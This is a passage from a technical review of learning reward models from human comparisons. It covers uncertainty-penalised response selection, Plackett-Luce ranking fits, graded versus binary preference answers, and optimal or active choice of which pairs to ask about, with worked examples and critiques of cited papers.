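| Response | True score | Fitted score | Standard error | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | 2.48 | −3.50 |
| a₂ | −1.0 | 1.36 | 2.48 | −3.60 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The penalty is 4.96 for a₁ and 0.04 for a₄, so the rule picks a₄. A standard error based on one answer is hardly reliable, but any penalty on a₁ above 1.4 would lead to the same choice.

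### The guarantee and the coverage condition

Suppose the confidence set contains θ*, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Then no pessimistic score exceeds the corresponding true score (both measured relative to v). The chosen response has the highest pessimistic score, so, writing u* for the best response's features minus v,

true score of chosen ≥ pessimistic score of chosen ≥ pessimistic score of best ≥ true score of best − 2r·√(u*ᵀW⁻¹u*).

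The shortfall is therefore at most 2r·√(u*ᵀW⁻¹u*), which includes the uncertainty of the best response but of no other. For the plain rule, a similar argument gives a bound that also depends on the uncertainty of the response it chooses, which the data may barely cover.

The factor √(u*ᵀW⁻¹u*) measures coverage. If it stays below some limit Λ, the shortfall is at most a constant times Λ√(d/n). Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their construction has d/3 prompts, and on each one, which response is best depends on a pair that receives only a 2/Λ² share of that prompt's comparisons. That leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) useful choices per prompt, too few to detect a score difference of order Λ√(d/n). The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant when scores are bounded, but the constant in the upper bound contains the large factor 1/γ from the error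 bound.

The radius is therefore a problem in practice. In the four-response example, 1/γ is about 290. If we use the version of the error bound with no unknown constant and allow a 10% chance of failure, the penalty on a₄ stays above 0.1 until n reaches about 170 million. Until then, the rule usually picks a₃, with a shortfall of 0.1. Using two standard errors works far better here, but does not cover all d directions at once. A large-sample confidence set that covers them all must multiply the standard errors by about √d.

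Subtracting the reference vector v from every feature vector leaves the fitted order unchanged but can change the penalties. Suppose the only two responses are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and people compare them many times. Both responses have the same first feature, so the data contain no information about its weight. With v = 0, both penalties therefore grow without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the coverage factor is at most 1.

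Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference v. This works badly in their own four-response example, where the most common response is a₂, which appears in every comparison. Relative to a₂, a₁ is well measured and has a pessimistic score of about 0.06, while a₃ and a₄ have large penalties. The rule therefore returns a₁ almost every time, whatever the single answer is, and the shortfall is 1. Using the plain fitted score instead gives an expected shortfall of 0.27. A sensible reference is a response that the developer would be content to return, because the rule chooses another only on good evidence.

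Pessimism can also do worse than the plain rule when the best response is poorly covered. If the true θ₁ is 1 instead of −1, a₁ is best, with a score of 1.1. With v = 0, the pessimistic rule still returns a₄, for a shortfall of 1. The plain rule returns a₁ whenever the single answer is right, so its expected shortfall is again 0.27. If both values of θ₁ were equally likely, the average shortfall would be 0.27 for the plain rule and about 0.5 for the pessimistic rule. The case for pessimism therefore depends on unfamiliar responses usually being worse than familiar ones, or on a bad surprise doing more harm than a missed opportunity.

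### When the plain fitted score is enough

Two recent theoretical papers support using the plain fitted score. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the expected shortfall from using this score decreases exponentially with n. The proof assumes that the compared responses come from the same language model that supplies the candidates, which rules out a design like the four-response example. It also assumes that the best response to every prompt beats the others by a fixed margin.

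The margin must exist under every scoring function the developer considers, not just the true one. This is a severe restriction for linear scores, because if the weights change gradually from favouring A to favouring B, they pass through a tie, where the margin is zero. A ball of weight vectors can therefore satisfy the assumption only if every vector in it gives the same best response, and then the developer already knows which response is best. Kang's theorem is more useful for a finite list of candidate scoring functions.

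Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, instead change the goal by adding the KL penalty, which language-model training usually includes to discourage moving away from a reference model. Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(η × score) and rescales. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than exp(η) times as likely as before, so an overestimated response that the reference model rarely writes remains rare. Wu and colleagues show that the plain fitted score gets within ε of the best penalized objective using a number of choices proportional to 1/ε. Zhu and colleagues had already suggested that InstructGPT's KL penalty acts as a form of pessimism.

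This result still holds only if the comparisons cover the pairs of responses that the reference model tends to write. Its constant contains 6η·exp(2η + 1), which is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5. Best-of-N sampling with a large N gives the score much more weight than a small η does. The paper's simulations use six fixed responses and η = 1. They collect new choices during training, so they do not test selection from an existing dataset.

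### Experiments with language models

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested an uncertainty penalty on problems with known answers. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used the network's prediction error on a new response as the measure of uncertainty. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 responses to each test problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512 responses.

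| Test set | Fitted score | Fitted score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but part of the gain on GSM8K comes from comparing at a value of N where the plain score was already past its peak. That peak was 79.3%, against 82.6% with the penalty. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty may work mainly by selecting typical, correctly formatted responses. In one case that Yu and colleagues describe, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Their measure is also not the standard error of a logistic regression. When a network reproduced the features more accurately,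 it detected unusual responses less well, which is the opposite of what one would want from a statistical estimate.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, come closer to the rule derived above. They fitted a linear score with 2,048 fixed features to human choices, allowing some people to be more consistent than others. They then ranked responses by the lower end of each score's confidence interval, which penalizes uncertain scores. They tested this on 805 prompts with up to 128 responses each, using a separate reward model to judge the selected responses. The penalty improved the basic best-of-N rule by 0.7% to 2.2% at all five values of N. Including three variants with other adjustments, it improved results in 17 of 20 comparisons.

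These gains are small, and Liu and colleagues report no margins of error for them. The penalty also did not stop over-optimisation. Judged quality fell by about 17% between N = 40 and N = 128, both with and without the penalty. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues subtract no reference vector, so the penalty includes errors that all responses to a prompt share. Another possible reason is missing features, which standard errors do not account for.

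For neural networks, developers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of combining the models' scores (the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) are limits or approximations of one formula. If uncertainty about the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty, or 1/η in the notation above. With β = 1, the formula subtracts 3.1 from a₁ and 0.0002 from a₄ in the four-response table, so a₄ wins. Above a β of about 2.3, the uncertainty penalty is too small and a₁ wins.

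Their paper contains no experiments, but it reviews earlier ones in which such penalties reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it, partly because the models in an ensemble can make the same mistakes. Taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that this rule can also be too conservative and reduce performance. Small ensembles give poor estimates of disagreement. With five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

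## Asking for one choice, a graded answer or a full ranking

The error bounds so far assume that each person reads two responses and picks one. People could also say how much better the chosen response is, or rank several responses from best to worst. These answers contain more information than a single choice, but using it requires a model of how people grade or rank.

### The probability of a ranking

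The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the responses have scores s₁, s₂, …, s_K in the order in which the person ranks them, the ranking has probability

P(ranking) = ∏ exp(sⱼ)/(exp(sⱼ) + exp(sⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

where the product runs over j from 1 to K. When K = 2, the last factor is 1 and the first is exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), which is the logistic preference model.

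Suppose a reader ranks A, B and D from the running example. The exponentials of their scores are 12.2, 7.4 and 2.7. The reader puts A first with probability 12.2/22.3, or 0.55, and then prefers B to D with probability 0.73. The correct order A, B, D therefore has probability 0.40. The next most likely order is B, A, D, with probability 0.27.

### Fitting whole rankings or pairs

The full fit finds the weights that maximize the product of these probabilities over all rankings. The split fit breaks each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats each pair as a separate choice in an ordinary logistic regression. Zhu and colleagues report that InstructGPT's reward model used the split fit.

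The two likelihoods are easy to compare for the ranking A, B, D. Let x = exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂)) be the odds of B over A, y = exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂)) the odds of D over A, and q = exp(−2θ₂) the odds of D over B. Then

full likelihood = 1/(1 + x + y) · 1/(1 + q),

split likelihood = 1/(1 + x) · 1/(1 + y) · 1/(1 + q) = 1/(1 + x + y + xy) · 1/(1 + q).

They differ only by the term xy. At the true weights, the full likelihood is 0.40 and the split likelihood is 0.37.

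The split likelihood is too low because it multiplies the probabilities of the three pairs as if they were independent, which they are not. A reader who ranks A above B and B above D has also ranked A above D, whereas a separate reader asked only about A and D would still prefer D 18% of the time. Three independent choices would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over D and D over A, with probability 0.17, but a ranking never does. The pairs also share the reader's impressions, so an unusually good impression of A helps it against both B and D.

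The split fit still approaches the true weights as rankings accumulate. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each pair on its own follows the logistic preference model exactly. For example, the three orders that put A above D have a total probability of 0.82, which is also the probability that people choose A when they see only A and D. Each pair's contribution to the gradient therefore averages zero at θ*, and correlation between the pairs does not change that average. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves that both fits converge when each item has its own free score. It also shows that the split fit makes each item's expected average rank equal to its observed average rank.

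### What a ranking is worth

Let n now be the number of rankings. For large n, Zhu and colleagues give the covariance of the estimated weights as

- I⁻¹/n for the full fit, where I is the Fisher information in one ranking, and
- H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n for the split fit, where H is the average curvature of the split log-likelihood for one ranking and J is the covariance of its gradient.

(The printed formula for I counts every pair twice because it lacks the factor of ½ that appears in the Hessian in the paper's appendix.) If the pairs were independent, J would equal H and the second formula would reduce to H⁻¹/n. The table applies these formulas to 100 people who see responses from the set A, B and D.

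| What each person provides | Standard error, accuracy | Standard error, brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two of the three, picked at random | 0.282 | 0.161 |
| The favourite of the three | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| A ranking, split fit | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| A ranking, full fit | 0.178 | 0.106 |

The full fit is only slightly more precise than the split fit. The bigger problem with the split fit is that ordinary regression software treats the 300 pairs as independent, so it would report incorrect standard errors of 0.163 and 0.093. An analyst who splits rankings should use the formula with J, or resample whole rankings instead of pairs.

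Longer rankings contain many more pairs, but the pairs overlap more. When all K responses have equal scores, the value of one ranking can be measured in independent choices between random pairs from the same list. It is worth 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) such choices with the full fit and 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) with the split fit.

| K | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in choices, full fit | Worth in choices, split fit |
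|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine is worth about a third of what its 36 pairs suggest. It can still save reading time, since 12 separate choices may require people to read 24 responses instead of nine. But the calculation assumes that people rank nine responses as carefully as they compare two. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven options, because people can hold only so much in mind. (Which lists to show is a separate question, which Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) address in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*.)

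Zhu and colleagues compared the two fits in a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9. They drew three-dimensional features and weights from a normal distribution and simulated between 10 and 500 rankings. Both fits became more accurate as n grew. The full fit had the smaller error, by a wider margin at K = 9. This agrees with the table, where the full fit extracts 6% more information at K = 4 and 14% more at K = 9. With equal scores, it never extracts more than a third more information, however long the list.

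Han and Xu likewise found in simulations that the split fit's standard deviation was only slightly larger than the full fit's. They recommend the split fit for measuring uncertainty because their variance formula for the full fit sums over every possible order of a list. With eight items per list, that takes 720 times as much work as the split fit's formula. The extra work comes from calculating the expected information, not from fitting the weights, and an analyst can often avoid it by using the curvature at the observed rankings.

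### Why the less precise fit has the better bound

The proven error bounds point the other way. For the split fit, Zhu and colleagues prove the same bound as for single choices, with n rankings in place of n choices and W averaged over all pairs in all rankings. For the full fit, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{W+λI} ≤ C·√(K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λR²), with γ = exp(−4LR).

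Here I is again the identity matrix. The full fit's bound is worse than the split fit's because it contains K⁴, which is 6,561 for a ranking of nine responses, and because its γ is smaller: at LR = 1, γ is 0.018 for the full fit and 0.105 for the split fit.

Both proofs divide the noise in the gradient by the curvature of the likelihood, as in the bound for single choices. In the split fit, each ranking contributes K(K − 1)/2 terms, each with a curvature of at least γ in the direction of its own feature difference. The curvature therefore grows with the number of pairs and cancels the growth in the noise. The proof for the full fit allows the noise to grow like K² but counts no extra curvature as K increases, so the squared ratio grows like K⁴.

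Zhu and colleagues suspect that the K⁴ factor comes from a loose proof, and the case of equal scores supports them. When the scores are equal, the full fit's curvature and the variance of its gradient both grow roughly in proportion to K, so the squared error falls like 1/K. Moving from two responses to nine makes the actual squared error about 12 times smaller, but K⁴ makes the bound on it about 410 times larger. The printed proof also has a gap, because it bounds a sum with one term for every pair in every ranking by a quantity that does not grow with n. The proof replaces a matrix with a multiple of the identity, and keeping that matrix fixes the gap but does not remove K⁴.

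The bounds are only upper limits, so a smaller one does not show that the split fit has a smaller error. The comparison of asymptotic variances is exact, and it favours the full fit because maximum likelihood makes the best use of large samples when the model is correct. But the full fit depends more heavily on the Plackett-Luce model. If people rank the top of a list more carefully than the bottom, the large-sample comparison no longer applies.

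### When grades make the ranking worse

A person can grade a single comparison as, for example, "slightly better" or "much better" instead of ranking more responses. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) argue in *When Less Is More* that an analyst may recover a more accurate ranking by ignoring the grades.

In their model, an answer is a whole number from −M to M, excluding zero. Its sign says which response the person prefers, and its size says how strongly. An answer of size k has probability proportional to

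exp(±f(margin) + ψ(k)),

with a plus sign if the person prefers the better response and a minus sign otherwise. The function f increases with the margin, and ψ controls how common each grade is. If f is half the margin, the sign follows the logistic preference model.

Xu and colleagues rank items by counting. One method adds up each item's graded answers and the other adds up only their signs. Consider two items, and let p be the probability that a person prefers the better one. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio of the grades, defined as the squared mean of their size divided by its variance. Each method's chance of a wrong order depends on n times the squared mean of one answer divided by its variance, which is

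signs only: (2p − 1)²/(4p(1 − p)),

graded: (2p − 1)²/(4p(1 − p) + 1/S).

The graded method therefore has the lower value unless everyone uses the same grade, in which case S is infinite. To match the other method on A and B, it needs 13% more answers if two-thirds of people say "slightly better" (size 1) and one-third say "much better" (size 2). This is the worst case for two grades, where S = 8. With five grades, S can be as low as 1.8 even if stronger grades are never more common than weaker ones, and the graded method then needs 60% more answers. Xu and colleagues also prove that, as n grows, the expected ranking loss from signs becomes negligible compared with the loss from grades.

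In their simulations with 10, 20 and 40 items, counting signs also gave a lower ranking loss in every setting, with four or five grades on each side and between 50 and 500 comparisons per pair. They also tested pairs of films from MovieLens, a film-rating site, treating the difference between one user's ratings of two films as a graded answer. They used 70% of the answers about each pair to decide which film people preferred, then predicted the direction of the other 30%. Counting signs predicted better, with a t-statistic of 18.6. But the test favours counting signs, because the majority's choice is the natural prediction when only direction is scored. The t-statistic is also calculated as if film pairs were independent, even though they share films and users.

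The theoretical result depends on the assumption, made in the formula above, that the size of an answer is independent of both its sign and the margin. Readers would then say "much better" just as often about A and B as about A and C, and those who prefer the worse response would be just as emphatic as the rest. Under this assumption, grades contain no information about the order, so adding them to the count adds only noise. A maximum-likelihood fit of the same model would not depend on the grades and would give the same weights as binary choices. The result is therefore a reason not to average grades as if they were measurements, but it doesn't show that people's grades are uninformative.

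### When grades help

Xu and colleagues find one reversal within their own model, for two items. Counting grades did better in small samples, and counting signs did better only above a threshold sample size, which was lower for wider margins. Ties appear to explain this. In their simulation with the closest pair and 50 answers, signs give the correct order about 58% of the time and grades about 62%, but signs tie 11% of the time and grades only 2%. If a coin flip settles each tie, signs rise to 64% and grades to 63%.

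The more important reversal occurs when people give stronger grades to wider margins. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model of this kind, the ordered logit. The person perceives the score difference plus logistic noise, and the thresholds on either side of the result determine the answer. Suppose there are four possible answers, with known thresholds at −1.1, 0 and 1.1, which make all four equally likely when the responses are tied. One graded answer then has as much Fisher information about the score difference as 1.3 binary choices when comparing A with B, and 2.0 when comparing A with C. An infinitely fine scale would raise these figures to at most 1.4 and 3.2. Grades help most when the scores are far apart, because a binary choice then provides little information.

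Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on reward models by fitting the thresholds together with the scores. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters made 282 errors on RewardBench after training on a dataset with seven levels of preference, compared with 433 when trained on binary choices. If the grades had been pure noise, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, they should not have helped. This is a single comparison, with one dataset and one base model. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) also found that finer grades produced better reward models, but it used simulated labels.

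Results also depend on how the analyst uses the grades. Developers have subtracted a larger margin from the score difference for stronger preferences, given those preferences more weight in the fit, or converted grades into assumed probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues compared these three methods with two versions of the ordered logit and a related threshold method. The ordered logit with symmetric thresholds had the best overall score in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, base model and test. This advantage is modest, but the ordered logit does not require the developer to guess how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better".

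Learning the thresholds brings back the problem of separation, which now occurs if some choice of weights and thresholds places every score difference in the interval for its grade. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this problem with a ridge penalty on the thresholds.

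## Choosing which pairs to ask about

The error bounds depend on the choice of pairs through the matrix W, the average of zzᵀ over the questions asked. A developer can get more precise weights from the same number of answers by choosing the pairs carefully. Statisticians call this problem optimal design. A plan gives each pair a share of the questions, and W is the sum of each pair's share times its zzᵀ.

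### D-optimal and G-optimal plans

A D-optimal plan maximizes log det W, the logarithm of the determinant of W. For large n, the weight vectors compatible with the data fill an ellipsoid around θ̂ whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det W), so a D-optimal plan makes this ellipsoid as small as possible. A G-optimal plan minimizes the largest value of zᵀW⁻¹z over all pairs. This value, the prediction variance, is proportional to the variance of a pair's estimated score difference. (Both statements ignore the factors p(1 − p) for now.)

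Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two goals lead to the same plans. They also showed that a plan is optimal exactly when its largest prediction variance equals d, so we can test a plan by computing that variance.

For every plan, the average of zᵀW⁻¹z, weighted by the shares, is tr(W⁻¹W) = d, so the largest value is at least d. zᵀW⁻¹z is also the rate at which log det W rises as a pair's share grows. If a pair had a value above d, moving some share to it from the others would raise log det W. A D-optimal plan already maximizes log det W, so the largest value under that plan is d. Conversely, if no pair has a value above d, no small shift of the shares raises log det W, and since log det is concave, no large shift does either.

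The table compares four plans for the running example. The last column gives n times the variance of the estimated score difference between A and B, calculated from the full Fisher information at the true weights.

| Plan | det W | Largest prediction variance | n × variance for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A/C, half B/D | 4 | 2 | 7.3 |
| All six pairs equally | 1.8 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Half A/B, half A/D | 1 | 4 | 8.5 |
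| A/B only | 0 | unlimited | 4.3 |

The first plan is optimal because its largest prediction variance, 2, equals the number of features. It includes no questions about A and B, yet it orders them more reliably than the third plan, in which half the questions are about that pair. A and C differ by two points of accuracy and B and D by two points of brevity, and these larger feature differences give more information about the weights. The last plan is best for ordering A and B, and also D and C, which have the same feature difference, but it cannot determine the order of the other four pairs.

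### Lopsided comparisons

One answer adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the Fisher information, so a pair with a nearly certain outcome adds little. For a fixed direction of z, a longer z increases zzᵀ but also widens the score difference s, which shrinks p(1 − p). s²p(1 − p) is largest when s is about 2.4, where people choose the better response 92% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) accordingly recommends comparisons that explore the whole feature space but have moderate score differences. It applies Fisher-information design to the last layer of a neural reward model.

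The ideal plan therefore depends on θ*, which the developer doesn't know. At the example's true weights, splitting the questions equally between A/C and B/D is still D-optimal. If readers were more consistent, with weights (2, 1), A would beat C 98% of the time, and the best plan would drop A/C and split the questions between A/B and B/D. Compared with the original plan at those weights, the determinant of the information matrix would be 2.8 times as large, and the variance of the accuracy weight would be lower by almost half.

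Because of the factor p(1 − p), the two goals also require different mixes of pairs. The theorem now applies to p(1 − p)·zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is again the Fisher information per choice, rather than to the variance of a score difference. To minimize the largest variance in the example, a developer would ask about A and C 65% of the time, because those answers are the least informative.

Because θ* is unknown, developers can use a worst-case plan, in which they replace p(1 − p) with its lower limit γ for every pair and so again maximize det W. Alternatively, they can use a plug-in plan, in which they estimate θ* from some early answers and treat the estimate as the true value.

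### The Dope algorithm

Mukherjee and colleagues use a worst-case plan in their algorithm Dope, short for "D-optimal preference elicitation". It handles questions with K answers each, and it has four steps:

1. For each question, add up zzᵀ over all pairs of its answers.
2. Find the shares of the questions that maximize log det W, where W is the weighted sum of these matrices.
3. Draw n questions at random according to the shares, and have people rank the answers.
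4. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood and sort the answers to every question.

They justify the second step by extending the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to matrices. A question's prediction variance is now the sum of zᵀW⁻¹z over its pairs, and the smallest achievable maximum variance is still d. The proof is the same as for vectors.

They also show that some optimal plan uses at most d(d + 1)/2 questions, the number of free entries in a symmetric d × d matrix. If a plan uses more questions than that, some combination of the questions' matrices equals zero, so the developer can shift the shares along that combination without changing W until one share reaches zero. The limit is 3 in the running example, where two pairs are enough. It is 666 with 36 features and 8.4 million with the 4,096 features of a large reward model, so the result guarantees a short list of questions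 only when d is small.

For choices between two responses, the largest squared error in any score difference is of order d²/n. Like the ranking-loss bound described earlier, this is the product of a prediction variance of d and a squared weight error of order d/n.

Uniform sampling can do much worse than the optimal plan on some questions. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example with L questions, where the feature difference is (1, 0, −1) in the first L − 1 and (0, 1, −1) in the last. They state it for graded answers, but it carries over to choices. With L = 400, uniform sampling selects the last question once in 400 times, which gives it a prediction variance of 400. The optimal plan selects it half the time, which reduces its variance to 2 but raises that of the other 399 questions from about 1 to 2. The plan improves accuracy on the worst-measured question but reduces it on the typical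 one, which is a bad trade for a developer who cares about average accuracy.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with four alternatives: uniform sampling, an optimal design based on the average features of each question's answers, sampling from cluster centres, and an adaptive method called APO, described below. The table shows how many questions the closest alternatives needed to reach their lowest ranking loss and how many Dope needed to match it.

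| Data | Questions | Answers to each | Features | Closest alternatives | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 400 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Uniform sampling was among the closest alternatives in the first and last rows. All three tests used simulated answers, although Nectar and Anthropic are public preference datasets. For those two datasets, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted weights to the recorded preferences and then drew new answers from the fitted model. The simulated answers therefore followed the logistic model exactly, and the tests do not measure how much Dope would save with real people.

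They tested whether a plug-in plan would do better in the simulation described earlier, which had two answers to each of 400 questions. Each plug-in plan followed Dope for the first few choices, estimated θ* from them, and used a new plan for the rest of the 500 choices. An ideal plan used the true θ*.

| Plan | Largest squared error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Dope | 15.8 | 10.7% |
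| Plug-in after 400 choices | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| Plug-in after 300 | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Plug-in after 200 | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Plug-in after 100 | 100.4 | 14.2% |
| Ideal | 9.2 | 9.2% |

Switching early was harmful, probably because 100 choices give a poor estimate of 36 weights, so the new plan avoids pairs that only appear lopsided. Even the ideal plan removed only one in seven ordering errors. This supports the simpler worst-case plan, at least for data like these. Li and Xu similarly suggest that a design based on Fisher information may be unreliable for small surveys, because Fisher information describes errors in large samples.

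Dope takes responses that are already grouped by question. Thekumparampil and colleagues also choose which K of many responses to show together, which creates a much larger optimization problem that they solve with a randomized algorithm.

### Asking about the most uncertain pair

A developer can also choose questions one at a time. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, propose a rule for this, called APO. After each answer, it refits the weights and computes √(zᵀH⁻¹z) for every pair of responses to every prompt, where H is now the total information so far plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The next question is about the pair with the largest value, whose score difference is the most uncertain.

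To motivate the rule, Das and colleagues construct a case in which uniform sampling fails. There are N prompts with two responses each. All but one have the feature difference (1, 0), and the last has (−½, ½√3). The true weights are α(½, ½√3), so the margin is α/2 on every prompt. If the number of choices n is much smaller than N, uniform sampling probably misses the last prompt. They set α = 2·log(N − 1), so every answer probably favours the better response. The best-fitting weights of length α or less are then (α, 0), which reverse the order on the last prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 choices, this reversal happens at least 98% of the time and causes a shortfall of 9.2 on that prompt. APO would ask about that prompt by the second question.

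Das and colleagues measure failure by the shortfall on the worst prompt alone, but the average shortfall over all 10,000 prompts is about 0.001.

They prove that APO's shortfall on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√(γn), ignoring logarithms and powers of R. The dependence on 1/√γ improves on the 1/γ in the bound of Zhu and co-authors. But in the example with 10,000 prompts, 1/γ is about 100 million, so even with the unknown constants set to 1, the bound would need well over 100 million answers to be useful.

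In their experiments, Das and colleagues used a batch version that replaces H with the running sum of zzᵀ. This version doesn't use people's answers to choose questions, so a developer could choose every question in advance. It also scores the pairs only at the start of each batch, so a batch may contain many near-copies of the same comparison.

On film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of 5,000 preference pairs chosen this way was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On a dialogue dataset, a language model trained with APO's reward model won 60% to 40% against one trained with random pairs. The dialogue test's set-up favoured APO because Das and colleagues, to show the value of careful selection, had built a pool in which 56% of pairs had close scores, compared with 43% in the original data.

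*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends the plug-in approach to choosing people as well as pairs. It gives each person a consistency β, which multiplies all the weights, and picks the pair and person that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. In the running example, a reader with β = 2 provides 3.3 times as much information about A and B as a reader with β = 1, but a third less about A and C, because the more consistent reader's choice between A and C is almost certain. The rule would therefore tend to send close comparisons to more consistent readers.

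### Concentrating on undecided pairs

The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that developers should favour the comparisons most informative about rank, and presents the determinant rule as a way to choose them. But the determinant measures how precisely the weights are estimated, and ranking two responses doesn't always require a precise estimate. If the interval for their score difference lies entirely on one side of zero, their order is clear even when the interval is wide.

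Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore minimize the largest value of

zᵀH⁻¹z / margin².

The number of choices needed to settle a pair's order is proportional to this ratio. With equal shares on A/C and B/D, the largest ratio is 29.2, for A and B. Putting 65% of the questions on A/B, 20% on B/D and 15% on A/C lowers it to 20.2, so the same confidence in the full order takes about 31% fewer choices. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of choices needed by any strategy, adaptive or not, that works whatever the true weights are. In the example, any such strategy needs at least about 24 choices on average for a 90% chance of getting the full order right.

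Since the margins are unknown, their main algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose order is already clear, and makes a new plan for the rest. They also offer a simpler greedy rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of its confidence interval − |θ̂·z|.

This is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. Suppose d pairs each measure a different weight, and one margin is ε while the rest are 1. A rule based only on interval width keeps selecting all d pairs until the hardest pair is settled, which takes about d/ε² choices. The greedy rule stops selecting the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε² choices. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 10,000 and 200 choices when d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

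Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset with frozen features from a small language model, choosing pairs in batches of 50. It led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random sampling, D-optimal design, APO and two other rules. D-optimal design did well early but stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which asks about the pair with the smallest estimated margin, started slowly but caught up. When selecting one response out of eight, the greedy rule's reward model also picked better responses on average, according to two other reward models, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

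Settling every pair, however, takes many choices. In the earlier example, responses F and B differed by a margin of 0.05, and it took about 7,000 choices to get their order right 99% of the time. Yet an error there makes a best-of-N system's output only 0.05 worse. A rule that prioritizes undecided pairs uses most of its choices on such cases. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not just pick a winner. That is a reasonable aim for training, but it does not justify collecting thousands of answers for every near-tie.

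### What adaptive questions do to independence

The bounds in earlier sections assume a fixed list of questions, so the answers are independent. If earlier answers influence later questions, each answer is still independent of the earlier ones given the pair shown, so the likelihood has the same form. But W now depends on the answers, so the proofs no longer apply.

For example, suppose two responses are tied, so each choice is a coin flip. The developer asks one person, and asks a second only if the first chose the response on the left. Half the time, there is only one answer and the left response has 0% of the votes. Otherwise, it has 50% or 100% with equal probability. Its average share is 37.5%, although the probability that a person chooses it is 50%.

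The simplest solution is to choose all the questions before seeing any answers, as Dope and the batch version of APO do.

Das and colleagues instead analyse the adaptive version of APO with a confidence set that allows for adaptive questions, because each answer's error still has mean zero given everything that came before. This introduces an extra logarithm of n in the size of the set. They must also show that uncertainty falls quickly enough. Let V be the running sum of zzᵀ plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Each question multiplies det V by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z. Because the features are bounded, log det V grows at most like d·log n, so the average of zᵀV⁻¹z over the questions is at most of order d·log n/n. APO always asks about the most uncertain pair, so this bound also covers the pairs it did not ask about. The final weights are the average of the estimates from all rounds, so the proof can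 average the errors in the same way.

When the rounds end, Zhao and Jun's main algorithm asks people the whole list of questions again and fits the final weights only to the new answers. Although the first answers determined the list, the new answers are independent of them. Repeating the questions doubles the number of answers, but it allows a confidence interval for each pair that avoids the extra factor of √d in the confidence set of Das and colleagues.

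The guarantee does not cover the methods as tested. The greedy rule fits the model to all its answers together, but the proof of its advantage uses an interval that is valid only when the questions are fixed in advance. The main algorithm starts with a warm-up that would take more than 5 million answers in the simulation with 15 features and 100 pairs. The tested version used 75 answers for the warm-up and reused all earlier answers.

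### The case for random pairs

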